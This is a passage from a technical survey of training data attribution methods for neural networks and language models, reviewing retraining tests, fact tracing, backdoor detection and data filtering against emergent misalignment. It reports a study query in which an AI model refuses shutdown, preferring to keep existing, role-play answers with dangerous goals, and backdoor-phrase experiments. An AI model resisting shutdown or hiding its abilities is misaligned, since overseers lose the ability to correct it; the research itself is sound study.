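Kreer and colleagues tested the scores by retraining a ResNet-9 with about two million parameters on subsets of CIFAR-10. Their method was about as accurate as EK-FAC, slightly better on small data sets and slightly worse on large ones. Both beat TRAK and plain gradient similarity, although TRAK normally averages several models and here had only one. EK-FAC was about five times faster. The scores varied considerably between seeds. Kreer and colleagues computed the linear datamodeling score by ranking queries within each retrained model rather than retrained models for each query, so their values are not directly comparable with those in most other papers.

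The retraining results for language models are weaker. On Pythia-14M, a model with 14 million parameters, the Bayesian scores reached at best 0.110 in a wide search over the sampling settings, compared with 0.221 for EK-FAC and 0.198 for gradient similarity. Kreer and colleagues blame the sampling, which is difficult in neural networks and is not guaranteed to converge. The settings also help define the distribution, so changing them affects what the scores measure as well as how accurate they are. For a photograph of a lemon, the Bayesian method rated images of oranges as helpful, while EK-FAC rated them as harmful. Kreer and colleagues suggest that both could be right, because an orange may help a model recognise fruit in general but make it harder to tell a lemon from an orange.

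The Bayesian method was also tested on Pythia models with up to 2.8 billion parameters, and it was about 100 times faster than EK-FAC on the largest ones. That test scored only 400 training sequences for 18 queries, so the time EK-FAC spends fitting the curvature was spread over few sequences. The Bayesian method used 2,000 draws, each of which requires running the model on every candidate sequence. This takes several hundred times as much computation per sequence as a single gradient, so the method is unsuitable for searching a whole pretraining corpus. It is better suited to a short list of candidates, especially since the same draws score every pair of training and query tokens.

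### Matching the method to the question and the available records

| Method | Question it answers | Access it needs, besides the training data |
|---|---|---|
| Influence function | How would the trained model shift if the example had slightly less weight? | Final parameters |
| TracIn | How much did the query's loss fall when the model trained on the example? | Several checkpoints and their learning rates |
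| SOURCE | How would the final model change, averaged over batch orders, without the example? | Several checkpoints, learning rates and step counts |
| MAGIC | How would this particular run have ended with slightly different data weights? | The ability to repeat the run exactly, including its seeds and batch order |
| Distributional attribution | How would the range of models that training can produce change without the example? | Many trained models, or the ability to train them |
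| Bayesian influence function | Do the two losses rise and fall together near the trained parameters? | Final parameters and enough computation for sampling |

For most language models, outsiders have neither the training data nor the checkpoints, so they can't use any of these methods. A few developers publish both, as with Pythia, so outsiders can run TracIn and SOURCE on those models. MAGIC is mainly an option for a model's developers, or for someone who fine-tunes a model and keeps a complete record of the run.

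## Influence estimates in large language models

Companies that build language models have run the largest studies of influence in them. At Anthropic, Grosse and colleagues searched pretraining text for the sources of an AI assistant's answers. Researchers at Cohere later compared the documents that influenced factual and mathematical answers. Both teams read the texts with the highest influence scores and drew conclusions about how language models generalise. Other researchers have since tested such conclusions using word search, retraining and models whose training data they controlled.

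### From shared words to shared themes

In one query, a user tells an AI assistant that an experiment is over and asks whether it consents to being shut down. The assistant refuses and writes that it would prefer to continue existing and learning. For a model with 810 million parameters, the 20 highest-scoring training sequences shared short strings of words with this answer but had little or nothing to do with its meaning. One was a news article about an Israeli government that had "no right to continue existing" because it had lost its majority. For the 52-billion-parameter model, the top sequence came from a science fiction novel in which a spaceship's computer, Hal, pleads with the crew to stay. Another described a man close to death in a desert. Both are about wanting to survive, though neither shares many words with the answer.

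Grosse and colleagues saw the same shift with model size for programming, mathematical reasoning and text in other languages. When the query was a plan for making paperclips, one influential sequence for the smallest model repeated the word "paper" hundreds of times. An influential sequence for the largest model discussed machines that might protect themselves from humans by hiding their abilities.

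The published examples look somewhat more sensible than the raw rankings. Sequences that got nearly all their influence from a few tokens often seemed irrelevant, so Grosse and colleagues treated them as spurious and usually showed the highest-ranked sequence that remained. They could not tell whether the excluded sequences were errors of the method or real influences. The assistant's answers came from a larger, fine-tuned model, while the scores came from pretrained models. The scores therefore concern how such an answer became available before fine-tuning, not why the assistant gave it.

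**Influence was concentrated, but no single text dominated.** In the 22-billion-parameter model, the top 1 percent of sequences accounted for 12 to 52 percent of the total positive influence, depending on the query. A score of 1 means that adding one more copy of the sequence to the training data would multiply the probability of the whole answer by about 2.7. Scores above 0.1 were rare, and no sequence scored above 1 for any of the eight queries in this analysis. For an answer several sentences long to become likely, its probability would have to increase far more, so Grosse and colleagues concluded that the model learned such answers from many examples.

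They also found no clear case of the model copying an ordinary answer from a training text. To check that the method could detect copying, they used six queries that quote famous passages, such as the Gettysburg Address. The top 100 sequences for these queries all contained near-identical passages. Direct copying is therefore unlikely to explain the ordinary answers, though the model may have memorised text in less obvious ways.

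Influence was surprisingly sensitive to word order. For the query "The first President of the United States was George Washington", where only the name counted towards the loss, the most influential training sequences consistently mentioned the office before the name. Grosse and colleagues then wrote test sentences about an invented president, Zorald Pfaff of the Republic of Astrobia. Rewording a sentence hardly changed its influence as long as the name came last. When the name came first, the influence fell sharply, and deleting the rest of the sentence made no further difference, so the remaining influence came from the name alone. Translation showed a similar pattern. For an English-to-Chinese query, one training sequence of English sentences followed by their Chinese translations had a score of 0.116. Putting the Chinese first reduced this to 0.030, close to the 0.020 for the Chinese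 text alone.

A possible reason is that a transformer processes earlier words from its lower layers upwards, but works out the details of the next word in its upper layers. Training on a sentence that begins with "Zorald Pfaff" changes how the lower layers represent the name, which does not help the upper layers predict it. However, influence functions only describe small changes around the trained model, so full training might generalise across word orders in ways that the scores miss.

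In three role-play queries, the assistant behaved like an AI with dangerous goals or a wish to survive. The top sequences for the largest model were mostly science fiction about such AIs and articles about the risks of powerful AI. Grosse and colleagues took this as weak evidence that the model was imitating descriptions of such behaviour rather than planning. If it had been planning, they would have expected training texts about complex plans to score highly. But a general ability to plan might come from many texts, each scoring too low to appear near the top.

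### Procedures and facts

Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, applied EK-FAC influence to two of Cohere's Command R models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters. They scored 5 million pretraining documents of 512 tokens each, or about 2.5 billion tokens. For each model, they used 40 factual questions and 40 questions that required simple mathematical reasoning. The reasoning questions covered two-step arithmetic for the smaller model, linear equations for the larger one, and the slope of a line through two points for both.

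In "Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models," Ruis et al. (2024) searched for the answer to each question in the 500 documents ranked most influential, the top 0.01 percent. For the smaller of the two models tested, they found the answers to 55 percent of the factual questions and 7.4 percent of the reasoning questions. For the larger model, they found the answers to 30 percent of the factual questions and none of the reasoning questions. The larger model's lower figure for factual questions is probably because its questions were more obscure.

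The documents that most influenced the reasoning answers often showed how to solve that type of problem. For the slope questions, one was a JavaScript function that subtracts the coordinates of two points and divides the results. Documents that explain the slope calculation in code or mathematics were among the 100 most influential for 16 of the 20 slope questions on the smaller model and for all 20 on the larger one. A document that influenced the answer to one slope question also tended to influence the answers to others with different numbers. Such correlations were mostly absent between factual questions. They were also mostly absent between control questions that looked like the mathematical ones but required no reasoning, so superficial similarity does not explain them. However, some of the correlation seemed to come from how the answers laid out their steps.

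Ruis and colleagues concluded that the models answer these questions by applying procedures learned from many documents rather than by retrieving stored answers. The evidence is stronger for arithmetic than for the other tasks. When they searched part of the sample for answers outside the top 500, they found individual reasoning steps for 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, so these documents were available but did not score highly. For slopes and linear equations, the search found only three steps altogether. The answers to most of those questions may have been missing from the sample, in which case their absence from the top 500 is little evidence against retrieval.

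The sample also covers only part of the pretraining data. If the models relied on rare documents outside the sample, even the top-ranked documents might have had little influence. Ruis and colleagues consider this unlikely for calculations with such small numbers. They also ran a retraining test on fine-tuning data, in which removing the documents with the highest influence scores lowered a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy more than removing the same number at random or by gradient similarity. This supports the scores in general but does not test whether the slope documents taught the models to calculate slopes.

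### Fact tracing against word search

Pages that state a fact are obvious candidates for where a model learned it. Chang and colleagues tested how often influence scores find such pages, using 5,415 facts and the eight-billion-parameter model for which they built TrackStar. They searched 19.6 million Wikipedia sentences, then all of C4, the model's training set. They compared TrackStar with BM25 and with Gecko, a network that places texts of similar meaning close together.

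They used the mean reciprocal rank to judge how well each method finds texts that state the fact. They used the tail-patch score to judge the effect on the model. This score is the rise in the correct answer's probability after one more training step, averaged over the top ten texts.

| Method | Reciprocal rank, Wikipedia | Tail-patch score, Wikipedia | Reciprocal rank, C4 | Tail-patch score, C4 |
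|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.592 | 0.41% | 0.687 | 0.83% |
| Gecko | 0.620 | 0.31% | 0.636 | 0.54% |
| TrackStar | 0.365 | 0.90% | 0.338 | 2.11% |

BM25 and Gecko were much better than TrackStar at finding texts that state the fact, but training on the texts TrackStar found changed the model's answers more. Even training on Wikipedia sentences labelled as stating the fact raised the probability of the answer by only 0.52 percent.

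The tail-patch score favours a gradient method, because the effect of one small training step is roughly a dot product of gradients. The score measures how the finished model responds to a text, not how much the model learned from it during training. Chang and colleagues suggest that facts learned early produce only small gradients by the end of training. This may partly explain why TrackStar found fewer fact-stating passages for the most common facts, those with at least 10,000 mentions in C4.

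They also examined which passages TrackStar retrieved instead. For facts with 100 to 1,000 mentions, nearly 40 percent of the top ten passages stated the fact, and another 40 percent contained all or part of a name from the fact. Some passages supported the answer indirectly. For example, when the model had to name a Dutch writer's native language, the top passage mentioned his birth in Amsterdam. Others were irrelevant, such as an advertisement for a comics podcast that ranked first when the model had to name the city where Cadillac was founded.

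TrackStar can also be useful when the model appears to be wrong. For 28.5 percent of 1,592 answers marked incorrect, it found a passage that supported the model's answer. Many of these answers were valid alternatives. For example, the answer key listed Ricky Gervais as a comedian, while the model called him an actor, and he is both.

### The tests by Li and colleagues

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, fine-tuned seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 and Mistral models with LoRA, then checked whether the highest-scoring training example belonged to the expected group. They tested DataInf, LiSSA and a plain dot product of gradients against representation similarity, which ranks training examples by how closely the model's internal state on each one matches its state on the query.

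In the harmful-data test, 20 harmful examples were mixed with different numbers of harmless ones, and the task was to find the source of a harmful answer. In another test, the expected source was an example of the same type as the query, such as a sentence expressing the same emotion. The last test used backdoors, phrases that make a model give harmful answers, and the task was to find training examples with the same phrase. The table shows the percentage of correct top matches for Llama 2.

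| Test | Dot product | LiSSA | DataInf | Representation similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful data, 20 harmless examples | 95.0 | 95.0 | 92.5 | 97.5 |
| Harmful data, 230 harmless examples | 0.1 | 0.3 | 7.3 | 97.7 |
| Emotions | 26.7 | 27.2 | 33.2 | 88.5 |
| Grammatical changes | 14.0 | 15.0 | 39.0 | 100 |
| Arithmetic problems | 98.0 | 98.0 | 99.0 | 100 |
| One backdoor phrase | 72.0 | 72.0 | 73.0 | 100 |
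| Five backdoor phrases | 42.6 | 42.6 | 26.0 | 100 |

Mistral gave broadly similar results. The failure on harmful data is especially convincing because the harmful examples clearly mattered as a group. Harmful requests succeeded 0.48 percent of the time after fine-tuning on harmless examples alone, and about 90 percent of the time when the 20 harmful examples were added. Yet for a query about insider trading, DataInf ranked advice on recycling paper as the most influential example.

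The other tests assume, plausibly, that the most influential examples belong to the same category as the query. But representation similarity would find examples of that category even if the model had never trained on them, so its high scores do not show that it measures influence. The influence methods may also have scored badly because they did not normalise the gradients, an omission that is easy to fix.

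Li and colleagues offer three explanations for the failures:

- **Approximation error.** They argue that when the Hessian has low rank, adding damping makes its inverse almost the same as the identity matrix divided by $\lambda$. The Hessian then contributes nothing to the ranking. This fits the nearly identical results for LiSSA and the dot product. But the argument also requires the curvature to be small compared with the damping. In a direction with curvature 1.9 and damping 0.1, the correct weight is $1/(1.9+0.1)=0.5$, while the approximation gives $1/0.1=10$. Low rank doesn't prevent this error, because training gradients tend to lie in the few directions that do have curvature.
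- **Uncertain convergence.** The influence formula assumes that the model is at a minimum. In their experiments, the accuracy of the influence methods fluctuated during fine-tuning, while representation similarity stayed accurate.
- **Parameter changes that do not reflect behaviour.** Fine-tuning on harmful examples moved the parameters by a distance of 0.13, and so did fine-tuning on harmless ones, but only the harmful examples made the model unsafe. Li and colleagues regard this as the most fundamental problem. However, an influence score depends on the direction of the shift as well as its length. If the query's gradient is $(0,\,1)$, a shift of $(0.13,\,0)$ does not change the query's loss to first order, while a shift of $(0,\,0.13)$ raises it by 0.13. Equal distances are therefore compatible with very different influence scores.

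These three estimators were unreliable in the fine-tuning experiments, which don't show how well EK-FAC or normalised scores work on pretraining data.

### Training with and without a property

A stronger test would establish which training data taught the model something before checking whether influence scores can find that data. Sindlinger and colleagues did this by training pairs of models, one on the whole training set and the other on the same data without any sentences that contained a chosen property. If only the first model learned the property, the removed sentences were probably the source.

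The models were of the GPT-2 type, and their training sets ranged from 68 million to 5.6 billion tokens. Four of the properties were grammatical:

| Construction | Correct | Incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| "There" with a quantifier | There are few cars | There are all cars |
| Reflexive pronoun | The boy hurt himself | The boy hurt herself |
| Question with "which" | Which girls ran? | Which ran girls? |
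| Word that needs a negative | I'm not playing anymore | I'm playing anymore |

A model passed a test item if it gave the correct sentence a higher probability than the incorrect one. Filtering usually worked as intended. With 5.6 billion tokens, removing sentences with words such as "anymore" lowered accuracy on that construction from 86 to 54 percent, close to the 50 percent expected from guessing. The "there" construction was an exception, because the larger models still did well on it after filtering. Sindlinger and colleagues suspect that the filter missed some sentences.

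Facts were harder to isolate. For each fact, such as Warsaw being the capital of Poland, the filter removed every sentence that mentioned both names, as well as sentences with only one of them if that name was fairly rare. Sindlinger and colleagues tested only facts whose names appeared together at least ten times in the training data. Even so, filtering lowered accuracy by less than four percentage points. The full model could recall only 52 facts that the filtered one could not for the general corpus, and only 261 for a separate model trained on 4.8 billion tokens of Wikipedia.

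The influence tests used only the items that the full model got right and the filtered model got wrong. Sindlinger and colleagues used three estimators (gradient similarity, TrackStar and K-FAC) to score a sample of 5 million sentences, plus the relevant sentences for each fact. To focus on the property, they subtracted each training sentence's influence on the incorrect version from its influence on the correct one. For example, a sentence about an injured boy might score 0.4 for both "himself" and "herself", so it would rank highly for the correct sentence, but the difference would be zero.

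Sentences with the property had larger differences on average than other sentences in most combinations of construction, estimator and training set. The lists of top sentences were less reliable. The table shows the highest percentage of the top ten sentences that contained the property, for the largest general-corpus model and the Wikipedia model.

| Property | Best influence method | BM25 compared with it |
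|---|---|---|
| "There" with a quantifier | 86% | Worse |
| Question with "which" or word that needs a negative | Up to 51% | About equal for questions, worse for negatives |
| Reflexive pronoun | 30% | Better, at 100% |
| Fact, general corpus | 35% | Worse |
| Fact, Wikipedia | 26% | Worse |

BM25 does perfectly on reflexives because the two sentences in a pair can differ by only one word, such as "himself". When one word-match score is subtracted from the other, only sentences that contain that word still score. For facts, the same subtraction removes every word except the name of the answer, so BM25 can't give extra weight to sentences that contain both names. It did much better on facts when it used the correct sentence alone. Its poor result in the table is partly due to the test, and does not contradict its success in Chang and colleagues' experiments.

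Real users often have no incorrect version to subtract. Ranking training examples by the correct sentence alone gave lists fairly similar to those made with the subtraction for the "there" construction, questions and facts, but the subtraction was essential for reflexives and words that need a negative.

**Many of the other top sentences were indirectly relevant.** A sentence such as "the boy hurt his knee" could help a model learn "the boy hurt himself", because both connect a pronoun to the boy. For facts in the Wikipedia model, 66 percent of K-FAC's top ten sentences contained only one of the two names, while 19 percent contained both. Sentences with one name are much more common, so some might rank highly by chance, but they might also teach the model which names are likely answers. Another 4 to 9 percent expressed the right relation for a different answer, such as naming the capital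 of another country.

Normalisation favours short texts, which probably caused some of the weaker matches. About 22 percent of the top sentences for facts had no finite verb, and most of these were short fragments containing a correct name, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23."

Sindlinger and colleagues trained only small models, each with one random seed. Their precision figures also count only sentences that contain the property. A sentence without it may still have helped the model, and checking this requires retraining without such sentences.

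### Removing the indirect evidence

In *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran this experiment for 15 grammatical phenomena. They trained five models with 67 million parameters, differing only in their initial parameters, on 2.4 million Wikipedia sentences. For each phenomenon, they used several hundred pairs of correct and incorrect sentences as a combined query and ranked the training sentences by normalised EK-FAC influence.

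They then used hand-written rules to exclude every sentence that directly contained the phenomenon, and took the 60,000 highest-scoring remaining sentences, about 2.5 percent of the training set. One example for reflexives was "Several of ESPN's personalities also portray themselves." It has a reflexive pronoun but lacks the relative clause in the subject that makes the test sentences difficult.

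Dai and colleagues removed these 60,000 sentences, retrained each model from the same initial parameters, and tested it on sentence pairs not used in the scoring. For comparison, they did the same with 60,000 random sentences of the same lengths and similar word frequencies. Removing the influential sentences lowered accuracy more than removing the random ones for all 15 phenomena and all five models. The average extra drop ranged from 3.2 to 44.4 percentage points across phenomena, with a median of about 12.

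Removing the 60,000 sentences that BM25 ranked highest lowered accuracy less than removing the most influential ones, so shared vocabulary was not the main reason for the drop. Removing a phenomenon's own influential sentences lowered its accuracy by a median of 11.4 points, compared with 0.3 for removing another phenomenon's, which suggests that the influential sentences were not simply useful for learning English in general.

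The rules also break down each phenomenon into structural conditions, such as a pronoun in a certain kind of clause. For the 11 phenomena that Dai and colleagues could compare, the influential sentences met these conditions more often than the random ones, by a median factor of 4.7. This supports the view that some of the indirect matches in Sindlinger and colleagues' lists were real influences. If so, the percentage of top sentences that contain a property understates how useful the list is.

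Of the language-model experiments here, this one gives the clearest evidence that high-scoring text affects what a newly trained model learns. But it tests large groups of sentences, selected with hundreds of queries, so it gives little evidence about whether the top sentence for a single answer matters. It also doesn't test whether the scores predict the size of the effect. The largest drops tended to occur for phenomena that the models had barely learned, such as one they got right only 31 percent of the time. For those, removing the sentences may have changed the models' response to the repetitive test templates more than their knowledge of grammar. The filters may also have missed some direct examples.

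### Do the methods agree with one another?

If different methods measured the same influence, they should rank training documents similarly. Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, compared 12 methods from four families, based on gradients, the model's internal states, separate text-embedding models or shared words. They used LoRA to fine-tune seven models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters on five tasks, and compared the methods on 1,000 random training documents for each model and task.

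Rankings from different families of methods had little in common. Gradient methods and text embeddings, for instance, had almost no rank correlation. These differences were fairly stable across models and tasks. Inspecting some of the top documents suggested that BM25 often matched repeated instructions in the prompts, while gradient and embedding methods often selected documents that required a similar kind of response.

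Agreement within a family of methods depended on how Schoenegger and Roth measured it. The gradient methods largely agreed on which documents resemble one another. But influence functions with an inverse Hessian had negligible rank correlation with plain gradient similarity, even though one method's scores could usually predict which of two documents the other would rank higher.

Schoenegger and Roth interpret this as agreement on the relative importance of documents without agreement on the complete ranking. A simpler explanation may be that their predictor can reverse a ranking. It is a classifier with a single weight, which is fitted separately for each query and can be negative. If one method ranks three documents A, B, C and the other ranks them C, B, A, the predictor can learn to reverse every comparison and be right each time. High predictability combined with an average correlation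 near zero suggests that the methods agreed on some queries and gave nearly opposite rankings on others. Researchers would therefore need to check the direction of a gradient method's scores before using it in place of a method that requires more compute.

Low agreement means that a list of "influential" documents can depend heavily on the choice of method. This study did not compare the scores with retraining, so the low agreement does not show which method is right.

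### From small models to large ones

Retraining experiments are only practical on small models, so it matters whether their results carry over to large ones. *Small-to-Large Generalization* (2025) gives encouraging evidence that they do for changes to whole data sets. It compares models with 57 million and 760 million parameters, trained on the same range of data distributions. The smaller model used 175 times less computation. When a change of training data raised or lowered the larger model's loss on a test set, it usually had a similar effect on the smaller model's loss. The strength of the correlation depended on the test set and on the size of the small model.

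Individual documents seem to carry over less well between models of different sizes. In the shutdown example, the 810-million-parameter and 52-billion-parameter models had completely different kinds of text at the top of their lists. Ruis and colleagues compared two models that had trained on the same data and answered the same slope questions, and found 20 documents explaining how to calculate a slope in their top 100 lists. Eighteen appeared for the smaller model and eight for the larger, so only six appeared for both. Chang and colleagues compared models with 154 million, one billion and eight billion parameters, and found that TrackStar retrieved more fact-stating text as the models grew and trained for longer.

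These findings are compatible because adding more code to a training set may help both a small and a large model, even if they learn most from different files. The experiments therefore directly support using a small model to choose between data sets, but not using it to find the documents behind a larger model's answer.

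## Correcting, removing and rewriting the examples that score highest

A developer can correct, delete or rewrite the highest-scoring training examples and then retrain the model. To judge whether the scores helped, the developer has to compare this model with one retrained after the same change to random examples. The developer should also compare it with a model retrained after changing examples chosen by a method that takes less computation, such as ranking them by loss or using a classifier that reads the text.

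### Wrong labels

The self-influence of a training example is its influence score when the example itself is the query:

$$\mathcal I(z,z)=\nabla L(z,\theta)^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z,\theta)$$

An example's self-influence, divided by $n$, estimates how much the loss on that example would rise if the model were trained without it. Self-influence cannot be negative when the Hessian is positive definite. A high value suggests that the model fits the example largely because the example was in the training set, and that the other examples would lead the model to a different answer, as is typical when a label is wrong.

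In linear regression, self-influence is proportional to the example's loss times its leverage. In the three-point example, the point $(3,6)$ has 7.6 times the loss of $(2,2)$ but 17 times the self-influence, because it also has higher leverage.

In Koh and Liang's spam experiment, where 10 percent of the labels were wrong, checking emails in order of self-influence uncovered the errors faster than checking them in order of loss. The model was a logistic regression on word counts, and the self-influence ranking used no test data. Koh and Liang repeated the experiment 40 times, flipping the labels of different emails each time.

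Leverage may explain the advantage over loss. An unusual email with a flipped label pulls the model towards that label, which lowers the email's loss and makes the error harder to spot by loss alone. The point $(3,6)$ pulls the fitted line towards itself in the same way.

Yeh and colleagues ran a harder test with representers. They took the automobile and horse images from CIFAR-10, flipped 40 percent of the labels and trained a logistic regression model, whose test accuracy was only 0.55. They then checked images in order of global importance for the assigned label, corrected the wrong labels and retrained the model. On average over five random splits, representers found as many flipped labels as influence functions did, and the retrained model was more accurate than the one corrected using influence functions. Both methods did better than checking images at random.

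But for this classifier, ranking by global importance gives the same order as ranking by loss. The global importance for the assigned label is $(1-p)/(2\lambda n)$, where $p$ is the probability of that label, and the loss is $-\log p$, so both fall as $p$ rises. The experiment therefore suggests that sorting by loss can match influence functions, although it did worse in the spam experiment. The two experiments differ in the type of data and the share of wrong labels, so they do not show which method is better in general. Sorting by loss is a sensible first step because it takes almost no extra computation. But it stops working once a network has memorised its wrong labels, and gradients from the end of training are then of little use too.

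### Four patients in a hospital data set

Influence scores can also reveal that a group is badly represented, even if every label is correct. Koh and Liang trained a logistic regression model on about 20,000 diabetic patients, with 127 features each, to predict whether a hospital would readmit them within 30 days. The original data included 24 children under ten, three of whom were readmitted. Koh and Liang removed 20 of the children who had not been readmitted, which left three readmissions among four children. The model then misclassified many children in the test set.

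The cause was hard to see from the model's weights, because 14 features had larger weights than the one that marks a patient as a child. Koh and Liang then picked a misclassified child at random and computed influence scores. The four children in the training set were 30 to 40 times as influential as the next most influential patients. The one who had not been readmitted helped the prediction, and the other three harmed it. Scores for individual features showed that the child marker accounted for much of this influence.

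A table of readmission rates by age would have revealed the same problem with less work, but someone would first have to suspect age. The influence scores were computed from a single mistake, without that guess. They do not show how to fix the model, which needs more data on children. Deleting the three harmful patients would leave one child in the training set, and deleting all four would leave none.

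### Concept Influence

Developers of language models often want to change a broad trait, such as a tendency to give harmful advice, but a single query represents such a trait poorly. *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a model fine-tuned on extreme opinions. When asked about revenge, the model recommended a weapon and also mentioned identity checks and privacy law. Ordinary influence scores for this answer were high for groups of training examples about legal terms, tax relief and cooking.

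Concept Influence replaces the loss on the query with the strength of the trait inside the model. A network's activations at a given layer form a list of numbers, $a(x)$, for each input $x$. Researchers can often find a direction $v$ in these activations that stands for a trait, for example by training a linear probe, a simple classifier that separates activations with the trait from those without it. The dot product $v^\top a(x)$ then measures how strongly the trait is present. With the sign that makes examples positive if they strengthen the trait, the score is

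$$\mathcal I_v(z)=-\nabla_\theta\big(v^\top a(x_q)\big)^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z,\theta)$$

The query still matters, because the gradient depends on the text $x_q$ used to measure the trait. For the revenge query, groups of examples about slavery, conspiracy theories and crime now scored high.

Kowal and colleagues also derive two scores that take less compute by replacing the inverse Hessian, and then the remaining link between the query and the training example, with the identity matrix. These are drastic simplifications, so only experiments can show whether the scores are useful. The projection difference measures how the training answer differs along $v$ from the answer the model would have given by itself. The vector filter measures the training answer along $v$ without comparing it with the model's own answer.

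Suppose one training answer measures 5 along an "evil" direction and the model's own answer to the same prompt measures 4.8. For another prompt, the training answer measures 3 and the model's own answer 0.5. The vector filter ranks the first example higher, with 5 against 3. The projection difference ranks the second higher, with 2.5 against 0.2, because the model would have to change its behaviour more to match that example.

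These are the times for scoring 1,000 examples. The times for the two gradient methods leave out the work of approximating the inverse Hessian.

| Method | Time |
|---|---|
| Concept Influence | 1,170 s |
| Influence functions | 1,161 s |
| Projection difference | 142 s |
| Vector filter | 57 s |

The main tests concern emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on narrow bad data, such as insecure code, makes a model behave badly on unrelated topics. Kowal and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1-8B on four data sets, each half harmless and half bad. The bad halves contained extreme opinions, dangerous medical advice, insecure code and mathematical mistakes. They removed the examples with the highest or lowest scores, retrained, and had another language model rate the answers for evil or sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user).

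In these tests, Concept Influence changed the traits more predictably than ordinary influence functions. The scores that take less compute were competitive when the bad data resembled the evaluation questions, as with opinions and medical advice. The vector filter sometimes failed completely on the mathematical mistakes, which look nothing like evil conversation. For sycophancy in the Qwen model, the projection difference was the best method on the opinions and medical data.

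Training on only the top 10 to 20 percent of examples often produced a more evil model than training on the whole set. This is partly because half of each data set was harmless by design, and a good ranking removes that half.

The vector filter, which needs the least computation, did best on real data. Kowal and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2-7B on the English part of OASST1, a collection of conversations written by volunteers, of which about 2 to 3 percent is toxic. Training on all of it raised the model's instruction-following score from 38 to 67, but also raised its evil score from about 0.5 to 2.3. Training on only the 5 percent that the filter rated safest produced the same instruction-following score and an evil score of 0.8. The evil score may be lower partly because the model trained on less data, since the score generally rose with the amount of training.

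### Deleting harmful examples

If every example in a data set is bad, a classifier that separates good from bad is little help in choosing which to remove, but some examples may still do more damage than others. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B on 5,900 examples of bad career advice. The model gave misaligned answers about 45 percent of the time. They then tried different ways of choosing 20 percent of the examples to delete, retrained the model, and averaged the results over 12 runs with different seeds and data orders.

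| Deleted 20 percent | Misaligned answers after retraining |
|---|---|
| Random | About 45% |
| Most influential | About 40% |
| Least influential | Almost 55% |
| Most harmful, according to WildGuard | No significant change |
| Least harmful, according to WildGuard | About 47% |

WildGuard, a classifier for harmful requests and answers, correctly marked all the examples as harmful, but its confidence showed less clearly than the influence scores which ones mattered most. The influence scores were also informative in the middle of the ranking. When Paulo and colleagues trained separate models on successive tenths of the ranking, the misalignment rate tended to fall along with the scores. The rate was about 20 percentage points higher for the top tenth than for a random tenth, and about 20 points lower for the bottom tenth.

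The cosine between gradients, which doesn't require an inverse Hessian, was only slightly worse than EK-FAC and much faster to compute. The scores worked best on the model that produced them, but scores from other models still helped.

When a data set mixes good and bad examples, reading the text can work far better. In a July 2026 post titled *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, Rosser and Lee combined 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 harmless chats. They used several methods to choose 6,000 examples to delete, then retrained.

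| Method of choosing | Share of the financial advice deleted | Misaligned answers after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing deleted | 0% | 18.7% |
| Random | 50% | 13.9% |
| EK-FAC influence | 71% | 12.2% |
| Change in activations | 68% | 6.1% |
| Linear probe | 76% | 2.7% |
| Language model as judge | 97% | 0% |

EK-FAC found more of the bad advice than the activation method, but deleting the examples it selected helped much less than deleting those the activation method selected. The probe did far better than EK-FAC and took less computation. The judge required the most computation, followed by EK-FAC, which took about two hours on eight H200 GPUs.

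The same methods mostly failed on ordinary fine-tuning data. Rosser and Lee trained a partly finished OLMo 3 7B model on about 25,000 examples and chose seven behaviours that appeared afterwards, such as using bold text, presenting both sides of an issue or telling users that their feelings are valid. Deleting the highest-scoring 10 or 25 percent of examples for a behaviour rarely reduced it more than deleting random ones. Refusing harmful requests was the exception, and probes and judges were best at finding the examples responsible.

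### Deleting, upweighting and rewriting the same examples

If deleting the highest-scoring examples doesn't change a model's behaviour as intended, the scores may have picked the wrong examples, or deletion may be a poor way to use the right ones. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, distinguished between these explanations by choosing one set of examples and changing it in several ways. They targeted abstention, which means declining to answer a question that has no reliable answer.

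They fine-tuned four models on the same 64,000 examples. For each model, they used EK-FAC to estimate every example's influence on 300 suitable abstentions, then selected 1,600 examples from each end of the ranking. In one example estimated to be helpful, a user asks for the social security number of Alice from Wonderland, and the answer is a refusal. In another estimated to be harmful, a user asks whether two obscure pieces of music are similar, and the answer is a confident comparison.

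Luo and colleagues then retrained each model from the start, in the same data order, after one of four changes:

- **Deletion** removes the selected examples.
- **Upweighting** doubles their weight in the loss.
- **Aligned rewriting** keeps each prompt but replaces the answer with one of 80 general-purpose abstentions.
- **Opposed rewriting** replaces the answer with one of 20 statements of willingness to comply.

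Deletion and upweighting had weak and inconsistent effects. They did not reliably work better than deleting or upweighting random examples, and sometimes moved abstention in the wrong direction. Using other weights did not help, nor did selecting 800 or 3,200 examples instead of 1,600.

Rewriting had a much clearer effect. The table shows the percentage of unanswerable questions on which each model abstained after aligned rewriting.

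| Model | Unchanged data | Random examples rewritten | Helpful examples rewritten | Harmful examples rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-1B | 35.4 | 38.5 | 43.0 | 49.0 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 47.5 | 47.6 | 56.1 | 63.2 |
| Gemma3-4B | 42.0 | 47.5 | 62.8 | 49.3 |
| OLMo2-7B | 46.9 | 50.2 | 59.7 | 63.3 |

Opposed rewriting lowered abstention, and in both directions the effect generally grew with the number of rewritten examples. Rewriting helpful examples often caused a large early change that faded as training continued, while the effect of rewriting harmful ones tended to build slowly and was still growing late in the run. In Gemma3-4B, however, rewriting the helpful examples had the larger final effect.

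The influence formula suggests why rewriting has a larger effect than deletion. Both remove the gradient of the old answer, but rewriting also adds the gradient of a new one. As in Yu and colleagues' fact-tracing tests, the gradient for a token shrinks in proportion to $1-p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gives it. If the model gives a token of the old answer a probability of 0.95, this factor is 0.05. If it gives a token of the new answer a probability of 0.01, the factor is 0.99, about 20 times as large.

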